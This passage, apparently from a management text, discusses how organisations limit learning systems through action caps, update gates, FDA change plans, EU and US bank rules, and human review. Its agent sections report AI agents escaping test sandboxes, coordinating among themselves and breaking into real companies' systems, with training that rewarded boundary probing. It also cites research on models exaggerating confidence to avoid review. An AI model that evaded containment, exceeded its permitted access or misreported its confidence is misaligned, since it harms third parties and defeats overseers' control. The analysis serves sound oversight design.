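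The authority divided the work so that no single group controlled a model from start to finish. An internal laboratory built prototypes. Case workers who knew the subject evaluated them and remained responsible for checking that the models worked correctly. A steering committee decided which models to use, and outside consultants then installed and maintained them. For one model, the developers suggested a threshold for acting on its output, and case workers could raise or lower it.

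Asatiani and colleagues conclude that envelopment let the authority benefit from models it could not explain while keeping the risks under control. Their evidence comes from interviews, documents and observation from eight projects, so it describes the practice well but does not show how many errors the limits prevented. They also chose an organisation already committed to explaining its decisions, and the authority half funded the position of one of the researchers, a doctoral student. A company under more pressure to cut costs might benefit less from the same committees.

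### Software agents

The authority could restrict its models' outputs because those outputs were narrow, such as a warning about a signature. A software agent is harder to restrict. It is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task by running commands, opening websites and operating other software. Nobody can list everything that an agent with a command line might do, so developers usually restrict what it can reach instead, by running it in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with limited access to other machines and the internet.

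In July 2026 this approach failed at OpenAI. The company was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability, so it depended heavily on the sandboxes. The agents were supposed to have no open internet access and no contact with each other, but some of them found ways to communicate, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

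METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an outside account of the events. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents had taken part in the attack. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential material from the report, although METR stated that it had removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

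The sandboxes had failed weeks earlier, and OpenAI had several chances to notice. OpenAI's own technical report gives the dates:

- On 26 May agents reached the internet without permission. Around the same time, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using disallowed connections.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test but advised that there was no need to stop the test.
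- On 5 July, after heavy activity by agents had caused an outage, staff took the affected service offline. They closed the weakness they had found, and security tests resumed on 7 July.
- On 8 July agents regained internet access. They broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.
- On 19 July an alert about different activity led to a new investigation. The next day, OpenAI connected its agents with the attack, which Hugging Face had already made public on 16 July.

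OpenAI therefore took 12 days to connect the July failure with its consequences, by which time almost eight weeks had passed since agents first reached the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not know what the internal team had seen in May. Like Knight in 2011, the company repaired the immediate fault and restarted.

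The formula for the worst loss shows how this intrusion differed from Knight's failure. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. That is fewer than three a minute on average, although most fell within a single day. Knight's system made 90,000 trades a minute, and a limit on speed would have stopped it at once. The damage from the agents grew because the attack continued for days.

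The objective mattered too. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, OpenAI's models had never solved 198, and some were impossible. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI also found that in one of the main model's training runs, agents had increasingly probed the boundaries of their environment, and that training had rewarded some of this cheating. If no permitted action earns a reward, training favours actions outside the limit that do, so the limit has to withstand constant attempts to get past it.

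OpenAI shut down the test and stopped all training and use of the main model involved. It had blocked direct connections to the internet but underestimated indirect ones through services the sandboxes shared. It is now adding two independent layers of network controls, so that a failure in one does not open a way out. It also requires automated monitoring of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. Staff are expected to pause the work unless the most serious alerts can be shown to be false within 30 minutes. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. This estimate comes from testing the monitoring on an incident the company already understood, so the monitoring may do less well on an unfamiliar one.

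### Limits that were never switched on

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, another AI developer, to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. According to the test instructions, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the test environment.

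Here the limit existed only as a sentence in the instructions, and that sentence made matters worse. The models treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise, partly because they had been given a false description of their surroundings. When they came across evidence that the targets were real, one carried on, another reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three cases, but they show why a company should not rely on a model's judgement in place of an action limit.

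The earliest of these three incidents took place in April, but Anthropic did not begin searching until 23 July. It had identified all three by the next day, so the delay came from not searching sooner. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

Trying to connect to the internet from inside the test environment would have exposed the mistake before the first run. Reading a sample of the records would probably not have exposed it, because the break-ins occurred in only 6 of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed. Someone who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing one. The lender can also test its cap directly by submitting a 401st loan in a trial account and checking that the payment system refuses it.

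In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. Its later statements gave more weight to the models' role. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses another case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a model internet access for a test and the model took unauthorised actions. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had given no warning of such serious misbehaviour. It has since added tests that include a wrongly configured task with no permitted solution.

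Anthropic also paused some training for several weeks (Nolan, 2026). According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, the company moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security and planned new rules for outside testers.

### Small actions that add up

Even a limit that works can miss harm that builds up gradually. Suppose a fault makes the lender's system approve 60 unsuitable applicants a day in addition to the usual 333 borrowers. The total, 393, is below the cap of 400. After a month, the lender has made 1,800 bad loans worth $9 million. After a year, when the first complete default figures arrive, the bad loans total about $110 million. The slow fault could put six times as much money at risk as the three-hour one.

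The lender can respond by setting limits over several periods. A cap of 10,500 loans a month would allow only 500 extra loans, or $2.5 million. The lender should also limit how far interest rates may move from its standard contract, because a system that may raise them by no more than 0.1 percentage points a week can still raise them by 5.2 points in a year.

In principle, limiting the effect of each action also limits their total effect. If no action can move an outcome by more than d, then n actions can move it by at most n × d. But this holds only if d covers every situation that earlier actions could have created. A $30 late fee may be harmless to a borrower who has $100 left at the end of the month, but the fourth such fee leaves the same borrower unable to pay the rent, so a lender that tested only a single fee would underestimate the effect of four.

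The problem becomes harder when many systems act at once. METR found that the agents in the ExploitGym tests could exchange messages using only the permissions they needed to install software. By pooling what they learned, they achieved things that none could have achieved alone. Limits set for each agent separately would not have accounted for this. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attack from the target's side, as many thousands of actions from a large number of short-lived sandboxes. A company that runs many agents needs limits on the whole group, such as a cap on everything that leaves the shared environment, and needs to watch for contact between agents that are supposed to work separately.

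### What tight limits cost

Limits can also keep a company from getting the results it bought the system for. A cap of 400 loans a day costs the lender very little, but a cap of 300 would turn away at least 1,000 of its 10,000 monthly borrowers and cut lending by $5 million a month. The rule against low first-year instalments excludes some good loans, such as those to people who have just started a business and expect to earn more later.

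Hugging Face ran into this problem during the attack. When its staff tried to analyse the attackers' commands with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. The company had to use an openly available model on its own machines. OpenAI had switched off comparable safeguards for the agents carrying out the attack.

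OpenAI had faced the same conflict when it designed its sandboxes. Some tasks required agents to install software or read websites, so the company allowed limited access and, in its words, "balanced security and utility". After the attack, it cut off nearly all outside connections from the research environment. By late August, some research was slowly resuming, while other work still waited for better controls. OpenAI described the cost and delay as significant.

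How much value a limit removes depends on where the value comes from. Most of the lender's profit comes from ordinary loans on ordinary terms, so it loses little by forbidding unusual actions and sending the exceptions to a loan officer. An agent is useful largely because it can find solutions its developers did not plan, and a short list of permitted actions would remove much of that usefulness. The company can instead narrow the agent's task and give it only the access it needs, rather than write rules for every action.

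A fair comparison also has to include what the company would do if it could not set limits. The Danish authority might have had to choose simpler, less accurate models if it could not have restricted how it used the complex ones. A lender that could not cap its losses might not let the system approve loans at all.

The lender could start with a cap of 50 loans a day, which limits the exposure from a sudden fault to $250,000, and raise it as evidence accumulates. A few weeks are enough to show whether the system sends duplicate payments or ignores its limits. Evidence about defaults takes at least a year, so the lender should keep a low cap on any new type of contract for much longer. It should also lower the cap after retraining, because the earlier evidence came from the old model.

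## Limits on when and from what the system learns

If the lender's system learns from new loans after managers test it, the test results may no longer apply. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *When Machine Learning Goes Off the Rails*, ask whether companies should let such products evolve or "lock" their algorithms and update them periodically, and how often any updates should happen. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) described the same choice for medical regulators in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*.

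The lender could freeze its system, so that new data does not change its behaviour until someone releases an update. It could release updates on a schedule, perhaps once a year. Or it could let the system learn continuously, adjusting itself after each batch of results without anyone approving the change.

### What freezing stops

Freezing prevents the system from learning new ways to improve its measure. A frozen system that sets equal instalments will not later learn that low early instalments postpone defaults. But it keeps any influence it already has. If the lender freezes a version that each month delays 400 defaults until after month 12, that version will delay 4,800 in a year.

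The same is true of the scoring example, in which the lender knows only whether a borrower has a steady job and offers better terms for better scores. A model frozen at θ = 0.2 raises repayment among people with steady jobs from 70 to 76 per cent in every new group of borrowers, for as long as the lender uses it. Its influence may grow, because applicants have more time to work out which answers raise their scores.

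Managers also need to check that a system is frozen. A language model's behaviour can change even when its parameters stay the same, because it reads notes it wrote earlier, as the pricing agents tested by Fish and colleagues did. If the lender used such an agent, it would have to freeze the parameters and either freeze or clear the notes.

Freezing also does not stop the managers' own outer loop, in which they can still select a version that postpones defaults. Managers who release once a year have one such opportunity a year, compared with 52 if they release every week.

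### Retraining as a feedback loop

Companies often treat retraining as routine maintenance. Perdomo and colleagues point out that when people react to a model, their data appear to drift, so the company refits the model, and the new model changes the data again. In the scoring example, a refit matches the repayment rates that the current model helped to produce:

θ(next) = 0.2 + 0.3 × θ(current)

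The 0.2 is the effect a steady job has without any scoring, and the 0.3 is the strength of the model's influence. The table starts with a lender that gives everyone the same score.

| Model in use | θ | Predicted repayment, steady job | Actual repayment, steady job | Percentage points due to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for everyone | 0 | 50.0% | 70.0% | 0 |
| First fit | 0.2 | 70.0% | 76.0% | 6.0 |
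| First refit | 0.26 | 76.0% | 77.8% | 7.8 |
| Second refit | 0.278 | 77.8% | 78.3% | 8.3 |
| After many refits | 0.286 | 78.6% | 78.6% | 8.6 |

A manager who compared predictions with results would see the gap shrink from 6 points to 1.8 and then 0.5, and would probably conclude that retraining was working. Meanwhile, the model's influence grows. The final θ is 43 per cent above the 0.2 the lender fitted to records without any influence. Although nobody was aiming for this, θ has moved more than a quarter of the way from 0.2 to 0.5, the value that fully exploits the model's influence.

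The speed of this loop depends on how soon results arrive. The lender measures results over 12 months, so each step takes about 13 months. Retraining every night would not speed this up, because the newest complete records would still be a year old. A news site that learns from clicks could go through the whole table in an afternoon.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated refitting settles on a single model if people's reactions are weak enough compared with how firmly the data pin down the best model. In symbols, the condition is ε < γ/β, where:

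- ε is the most that the data can move when the model's parameters move by one unit;
- γ measures how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from the best fit;
- β is the most that the slope of the error can change when the model or the data move by one unit.

Each refit multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ. If this number is below 1, the distance shrinks towards zero and every starting point leads to the same model. In the scoring example, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. With ε = 0.3, the distance from the final value falls from 0.286 to 0.086 and then to 0.026.

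If the condition fails, retraining may still settle, but it is no longer guaranteed to. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which it never does. In lending terms, suppose the lender offers a payment holiday whenever the model puts the risk of default at one half or more, and the holiday always prevents the default. If the model predicts that everyone will default, the lender offers everyone a holiday and nobody defaults. After retraining on those records, the model predicts no defaults, so the lender stops offering holidays and everyone defaults. The predicted risk alternates between 1 and 0 forever and is completely wrong each time.

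Continuous learning usually takes a small step after each batch of data instead of refitting the whole model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this also settles, but the proof only covers weaker reactions from people than their proof for full refits does. Both results assume that the same model always produces the same data, so they don't cover a recession or a new competitor, which can change the data even if the model stays the same.

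Even when retraining settles, the result may be harmful. If ε were 0.6 in the scoring example, the condition would still hold and θ would approach 0.5. Everyone with a steady job would then repay and everyone else would default. The model would predict every outcome correctly, but its predictions would have helped cause most of them.

### Choosing the records

The lender can break the loop by choosing which records the model learns from. Each month, a holdout group of 500 borrowers gets the old standard contract regardless of their scores, so a model fitted only to this group would give θ near 0.2 every time. Over a year the group includes 6,000 borrowers, enough to estimate θ with a standard error of about 0.006. The group's data also reflect changes in the economy, so the model can keep up with them without learning from its own effects.

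This would make the model less accurate, because it would predict how people repay on the standard contract rather than on the terms the system sets. In the example, its predictions would stay 6 points away from actual repayment on those terms. Staff who monitored only that gap might report that the model had deteriorated. The lender would have to decide in advance that it prefers a steady 6-point error to a shrinking one that hides the system's growing influence on repayment.

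Training on records that outsiders can write requires more care than training on records of payments. Microsoft's chatbot Tay became offensive within a day because it learned from whatever users sent it. Similarly, a lender that retrained its model on applicants' descriptions of their own finances would let applicants influence the next version. Payroll data from employers would be harder to manipulate.

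### An update gate

An update gate is a set of checks that a new version must pass before it replaces the old one. For the lender, it could work as follows:

1. Staff record which loans they used to train the new version, and which earlier version set the terms of each loan.
2. They run the new version on a fixed test set, a collection of past cases that nobody has used for training.
3. They compare it with the old version on the same cases, using a margin they chose before seeing the results.
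4. If it passes, they release it to a small share of applicants, under a low cap on lending.
5. They keep the old version ready, and decide beforehand which results will make them restore it. This is called a rollback.

The choice of test cases can change which version appears more accurate. Suppose the lender in the scoring example wants to replace θ = 0.2 with the first refit, 0.26. On the original records, from before any scoring, the new version has the higher error, 0.214 against 0.210. On the latest borrowers it has the lower error, 0.182 against 0.186, because the old version has already changed how they repay. Every step of the loop would therefore pass a gate that uses only recent cases. But the original records become less relevant as the economy changes, so the lender should also test on recent borrowers from the holdout group.

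A small release gives only a rough idea of whether defaults have changed. If a lender tries the new version on 500 borrowers and 6 per cent default, the standard error of that rate is about 1 percentage point. A rollback is less complete in lending than it was for GPT-4o, because existing borrowers keep their contracts. The first step matters because these borrowers' records will enter the next round of training unless staff know which loans to leave out.

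*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a real gate of this kind. Fibresolve examines chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Version 1 used only the scan, while version 2 also uses age, sex and lung capacity. The team ran both versions on the same 300 patients, none of whom had been in the training data. Version 2 had to meet the minimum scores set for version 1, and it could not be more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 at recognising either people with the disease or people without it.

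The update passed easily. Version 2 recognised 44.6 per cent of the 83 patients with the disease, compared with 41.0 per cent for version 1, a net gain of three patients. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference ran from 1.2 points worse to 9.1 points better. This is good evidence that the update did no great harm and weak evidence that it helped. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with IMVARIA, the company that makes Fibresolve.

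With a margin like this, performance can slip if the company compares each new version only with the one before it. Five updates that each lost 3 points could all pass, and the last would be 15 points worse than the original. Comparing every version with the original prevents this. If the company keeps reusing the same 300 patients, a version may also pass by luck after enough attempts.

### Change control plans for medical devices

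Fibresolve's maker could update it this way because of an arrangement with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA normally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. Significant changes generally require a new submission, so makers of learning systems have a reason to keep them frozen. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve such an arrangement, called a predetermined change control plan, along with the device.

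The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) lists three parts:

- a description of a limited number of specific changes, including how often the maker will make them and whether software will apply them automatically;
- a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests that a new version must pass, and how the maker will release the update and inform users;
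- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the tests keep the risks under control.

The FDA's 2025 version of the guidance keeps this structure. A maker that makes a listed change according to the protocol needs no new FDA review but must document the change. If the updated device fails its tests, the maker cannot use the plan to release it. Significant changes outside the plan will probably need a new submission, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction against a maker that departs from its plan. Changing the plan also generally requires FDA review, so a maker generally can't lower the pass mark on its own after a disappointing result.

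The FDA is willing to consider plans for automatic updates and suggests that makers set clear limits on how far the updates can go. But such a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning, as *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out. A lender could apply the same idea by letting θ move automatically only between 0.18 and 0.22. In the scoring example, the first refit would otherwise raise θ to 0.26, but the limit would hold it at 0.22, where the model's influence on repayment is 6.6 points instead of 7.8. Staff would then have to find out why θ had reached the limit.

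Few makers have used these plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which only 43 (5.4 per cent) had one. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the researchers consider this a missed opportunity to improve devices and think that unidentified barriers remain. Use may be rising, since another review found 34 radiology devices with plans, 22 of which received clearance in 2025.

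That review, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, criticises the plans' public summaries for not describing continuous monitoring of performance or how much decline would trigger retraining. The full plans may contain these details, because makers can keep trade secrets out of the summaries. Still, a hospital may not be able to find out when its scanner software will change.

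The arrangement suits diagnosis better than lending. Fibresolve's predictions did not affect whether the patients in its test set had the disease, so their records are a fair test of any version. Old loan records cannot show how borrowers would respond to new terms. A lender that copied the FDA's plans would also need to specify a holdout group and a limit on the system's influence.

### European law and American bank guidance

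Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers the feedback loop in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go into use. Their developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs, and must address any such loops with suitable measures. The Act generally treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so the duty could apply to the lender.

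The wording is open to dispute. A lender that refits its model by hand once a year might say that its system does not continue to learn, although refitting by hand produces the same sequence in the scoring example. It might also deny that the outputs are biased, because after enough refits they match every repayment record. A comparison with the holdout group would answer the second argument by showing how much of the repayment gap the model causes.

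Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Like the American plans, the article exempts changes that the provider defined at the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be. If "periodic retraining to maintain accuracy" were detailed enough, the exemption would cover every row of the retraining table.

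Neither duty applies yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

American banks have had guidance on statistical models for much longer, but that guidance is now looser. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other agencies, replaced the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7. It recommends that banks generally validate a model before first using it, compare its output with real results and monitor it for deterioration. It also recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing to get the model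 changed.

A bank that ignores this guidance will not face supervisory criticism for that alone, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The example lender, which lends $600 million a year, would be far below that. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents but covers other learned models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, withdrew separate 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models and announced that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

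The guidance says banks should consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping a model when results differ from its predictions, but doing so could itself drive the loop. The guidance lists changes in clients, products and markets as reasons to check performance, but not changes the model has caused. A lender in the scoring example could follow this advice carefully, refit the model each time and report steadily better accuracy while the model's influence grew.

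### What freezing costs

A frozen model can become badly wrong. In 2008 Google researchers found that searches about flu tracked its spread, and the company built a model to predict outbreaks from them. The model was accurate at first, but by 2013 it was predicting twice as much flu as there was, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The exact causes remain unknown, but people had changed how they searched, partly because Google had changed its own product. Google tried several times to repair the model and dropped it in 2015. The case suggests that updates cannot always fix a model once the relationship it depends on no longer holds.

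Sudden changes can do similar damage. CSET reports that the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted software for online retail, stock control and fraud detection because people abruptly started buying different things. It considers continuous learning most suitable where new data arrive all the time and no single decision has high stakes, as in translation and web search. Search is a doubtful example, though. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that a result's position strongly affects how many clicks it gets, so a search engine that learned from clicks without correcting for position would partly be learning from its own ranking.

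Other systems perform almost as well without updates. The gain from Fibresolve's update was too small to distinguish from chance, so delaying it a year to test it properly would have made almost no difference to performance.

Because the lender's results arrive slowly, freezing the model also does less harm. With continuous learning, the newest loans with a complete 12-month record are about a year old. With annual updates, the newest loans the model has learned from are between one and two years old, depending on how recently the lender released it. Annual updates therefore add six months, on average, to a delay that is already about a year.

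Suppose a recession raises the default rate among approved borrowers from 6 to 9 per cent. That means 300 more defaults a month, on loans totalling $1.5 million. The change would not appear in the 12-month figures used by either kind of system for a year, but staff could notice missed first instalments within about two months. They could then approve fewer applicants or lower the cap on lending without retraining anything. Fraud detection is different, because criminals may change their methods within days and the company often learns of a fraud soon after it happens. A fraud model that changed only once a year could be useless for most of that year.

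The lender can also plan for an early update when conditions change. If missed payments rise equally among borrowers on the system's terms and those on the standard contract, the likely cause is the economy, and managers have good reason to refit the model. If missed payments rise only among borrowers on the system's terms, the more likely cause is the terms themselves, and managers should correct them before training another version on the results.

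## Human approval, override and shutdown

A lender that tests every update and caps its daily lending will still make some bad loans within those limits, so it could also require a loan officer to approve each contract, let managers overrule the system, and give someone the power to switch it off. People can hold these formal rights without having much effect on what the system does.

### Formal and real authority

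*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for instance, have formal authority over a company's directors but often little control over them. The paper attributes the gap to differences in information. A boss can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but she will usually let it stand if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things.

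In their model, a boss chooses among projects that look identical until someone investigates them, and at least one would do serious damage. She becomes informed with probability E and then picks her favourite, which is worth B to her. If she stays uninformed, her subordinate may still be informed, with probability e. He recommends his own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average, where α is between 0 and 1 and shows how closely their interests agree. She accepts, because a project she picked blindly could be far worse. If neither is informed, they do nothing. Her expected payoff is

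E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − the cost of investigating

Suppose the lender's manager is the boss, and the system proposes lending policies. The system is informed 90 per cent of the time, and α is 0.7.

| Chance that the manager is informed | Manager decides | System decides | No policy chosen | Value before costs, as a share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 18% | 2% | 92.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 45% | 5% | 81.5% |
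| 10% | 10% | 81% | 9% | 66.7% |

The manager has the same right to overrule the system in every row, but in the last row the system makes eight times as many decisions as she does. When she is uninformed, her best choice is to approve its proposals unread, so telling her to be more critical won't help unless she also gets more time or better information. Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency shift real authority to subordinates. The lender can also reduce the damage by giving the system a better objective. Raising α to 0.95 would increase the value in the last row to 87 per cent.

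Aghion and Tirole also see an advantage in giving up some control, because a subordinate works harder to find good projects if his boss is less likely to overrule him. This reason for giving up control is weaker for a learning system, which isn't discouraged when a manager rejects its proposals.

### Who draws up the options

A manager who studies every option can still have little control over a decision if the system chose the options. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) makes this point about research teams, where whoever selects the evidence and alternatives can shape a decision without the authority to approve it.

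If the lender bought its system from a vendor, the vendor's choices also affect the list. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) takes its title from its term for the range of recommendations a system can produce under the values its vendor trained into it. A customer can shift the recommendations within this range by changing the instructions, but in Park's model only the vendor can widen the range.

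Suppose a system recommends the cautious one of two options with probability p under neutral instructions. To make it favour the other option, new instructions must change its behaviour by at least

−½ × ln(4p(1 − p))

on a standard scale for the difference between two probability distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This threshold is 0.51 if p is 0.9 and 1.61 if p is 0.99. If the vendor's training allows less change than that, no instructions will reverse the recommendation. Customers can't observe how much change the training allows, so Park tested whether reversals occurred.

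He wrote 20 business dilemmas. In one, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing and monitor it or halt production to find the source. He put each dilemma to four language models 50 times in neutral terms, then 50 times under each of three pressures: a duty to shareholders, imminent bankruptcy and threatening competitors. He counted a reversal when a model chose the cautious option at least half the time in neutral terms but less than half the time under pressure.

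| Model | Dilemmas where it favoured caution | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after alignment training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

The two Llama versions provide the best evidence because they differ only in the training that followed the initial model. Neither commercial model reversed on any dilemma about physical safety or honesty. Many companies would welcome that, since a lender doesn't want an assistant that recommends deceiving borrowers whenever profits fall. But managers may not know which other options the training has ruled out.

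In another experiment, Park asked the Llama models to rank five groups by priority in decisions such as cutting costs. Before alignment training, the model put shareholders first in 69 per cent of answers and customers first in 8 per cent. Afterwards, it put shareholders first in 28 per cent and customers first in 42 per cent. The groups' average weights were almost as unequal as before, so the training had mostly changed which groups the model favoured.

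The models were small, and the pressures were deliberately simple. A manager with a detailed argument might have changed more answers, so the experiment can't establish that any option was out of reach. Still, the method is easy to copy. Park recommends running such tests before giving a system a role and whenever the vendor updates it. The lender could also have staff write some of the policies on each shortlist before they see the system's suggestions.

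Information can also get lost on its way to the person who approves a decision. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, calls this qualification attrition. Suppose an analyst reports that a policy lowers 12-month defaults but raises instalments from $50 to $367 in the second year. The system's summary keeps the default rate and leaves out the instalments, and a manager's briefing keeps only the recommendation. Each document is accurate, but the executive who signs doesn't know the main objection. Hill's account is theoretical and does not estimate how often this happens.

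### How many cases people can review

The lender receives about 1,000 applications a day. Reviewing them all at ten minutes each takes 167 hours, a full day's work for 21 people. If applications arrive seven days a week and staff work five, the lender needs 29 reviewers. If it employs only four, they have less than two minutes for each application. The lender may still have a policy that a person approves every loan, but its reviewers will be in much the same position as the uninformed manager in the last row of the first table.

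The lender could instead review a random sample. Reviewing fifty applications a day takes one person a little over eight hours. If a fault affects 1 per cent of applications, the sample has a 39 per cent chance of including at least one affected application on the first day and a 92 per cent chance within five days. Sampling is therefore a good way to discover a repeated fault, provided the reviewer recognises it. But it lets 95 per cent of individual mistakes through, so it can't replace approval where a single mistake would do serious harm.

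A third option is to review only the cases the system flags as uncertain. This directs staff to the hardest decisions, but it also means the system determines which cases they check. A loan with $50 instalments in the first year looks extremely safe on the 12-month measure, so the system would be unlikely to flag it, and even careful reviewers could go years without seeing one.

Flagging also gives a system a reason to exaggerate its confidence. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that report their confidence and may act alone if it is high enough. Suppose the lender's system must report at least 90 per cent confidence to avoid review, but the true chance of repayment is 80 per cent. Under a common scoring rule, the expected penalty for misreporting confidence is the square of the error, so overstating it by 0.1 loses the system 0.01 points.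 If the system gains more than 0.01 points by avoiding review, training will favour the exaggeration.

The lender might never set such a reward deliberately, but managers create the same effect if they choose versions because they send fewer cases to staff. Exaggeration also takes time to detect. If the true repayment rate is 80 per cent, detecting a 10-point exaggeration at two standard errors takes about 64 loans, and detecting a 5-point one takes about 256. The lender has to wait a year for those results. Lovén and colleagues report that experiments with open language models confirmed their predictions. One of their remedies is to separate the roles. The lender could do this by having a different model, one that isn't rewarded for avoiding review, decide what to flag.

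Reviewing both flagged cases and a random sample is safer than reviewing either alone. Suppose two reviewers check 50 flagged applications a day and 50 random ones from the other 950. If they find mistakes in 4 per cent of the random cases over a month, about 38 mistakes a day are going unflagged. Without the random sample, the lender could not estimate that number.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) applies the idea of span of control, the number of workers a manager can supervise effectively, to human oversight of AI agents. Here it means the number of agents one person can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. The paper gives no single figure, because the number depends on the task, and it recommends tighter control over actions that nobody can undo. A lender might therefore have officers approve unusual loans before payment but check only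 a sample of reminder letters.

### When people overrule the system

A reviewer with enough time may still make the wrong decision. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 companies that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test sorted applicants into three groups by score, and managers could override it. The study counted it as an exception when, for example, a manager hired someone from the middle group while passing over an applicant from the top group.

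*Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that workers stayed about 15 per cent longer after companies adopted a hiring test. But managers who made more exceptions to its recommendations hired people who left sooner, even when they had similar applicants to choose from. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often made these exceptions because of bias or error. Length of service is only one sign of a good employee, but they found it unlikely that managers were giving it up to get workers who were better in other ways.

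*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail judges in a large city in the eastern United States. An algorithm estimated each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested for a new crime and recommended release or detention, but judges could overrule it. The paper compares each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants, so that differences in strictness would not distort the comparison.

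The researchers had no data on how detained defendants would have behaved if released, just as the lender has none on whether rejected applicants would have repaid. But the courts assigned cases to judges almost at random, and some judges released many more people than others, so the researchers could use outcomes under lenient judges to estimate what would have happened if stricter judges had released the people they detained.

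On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Nearly 70 per cent of judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. Ninety per cent did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent did better. The better judges overruled it about as often as their colleagues and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court couldn't identify them by counting overrides. They seem to have made better use of facts the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became stricter with low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

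The evidence from medicine is similarly mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which most departures from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. They also cite a finding that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because they know more.

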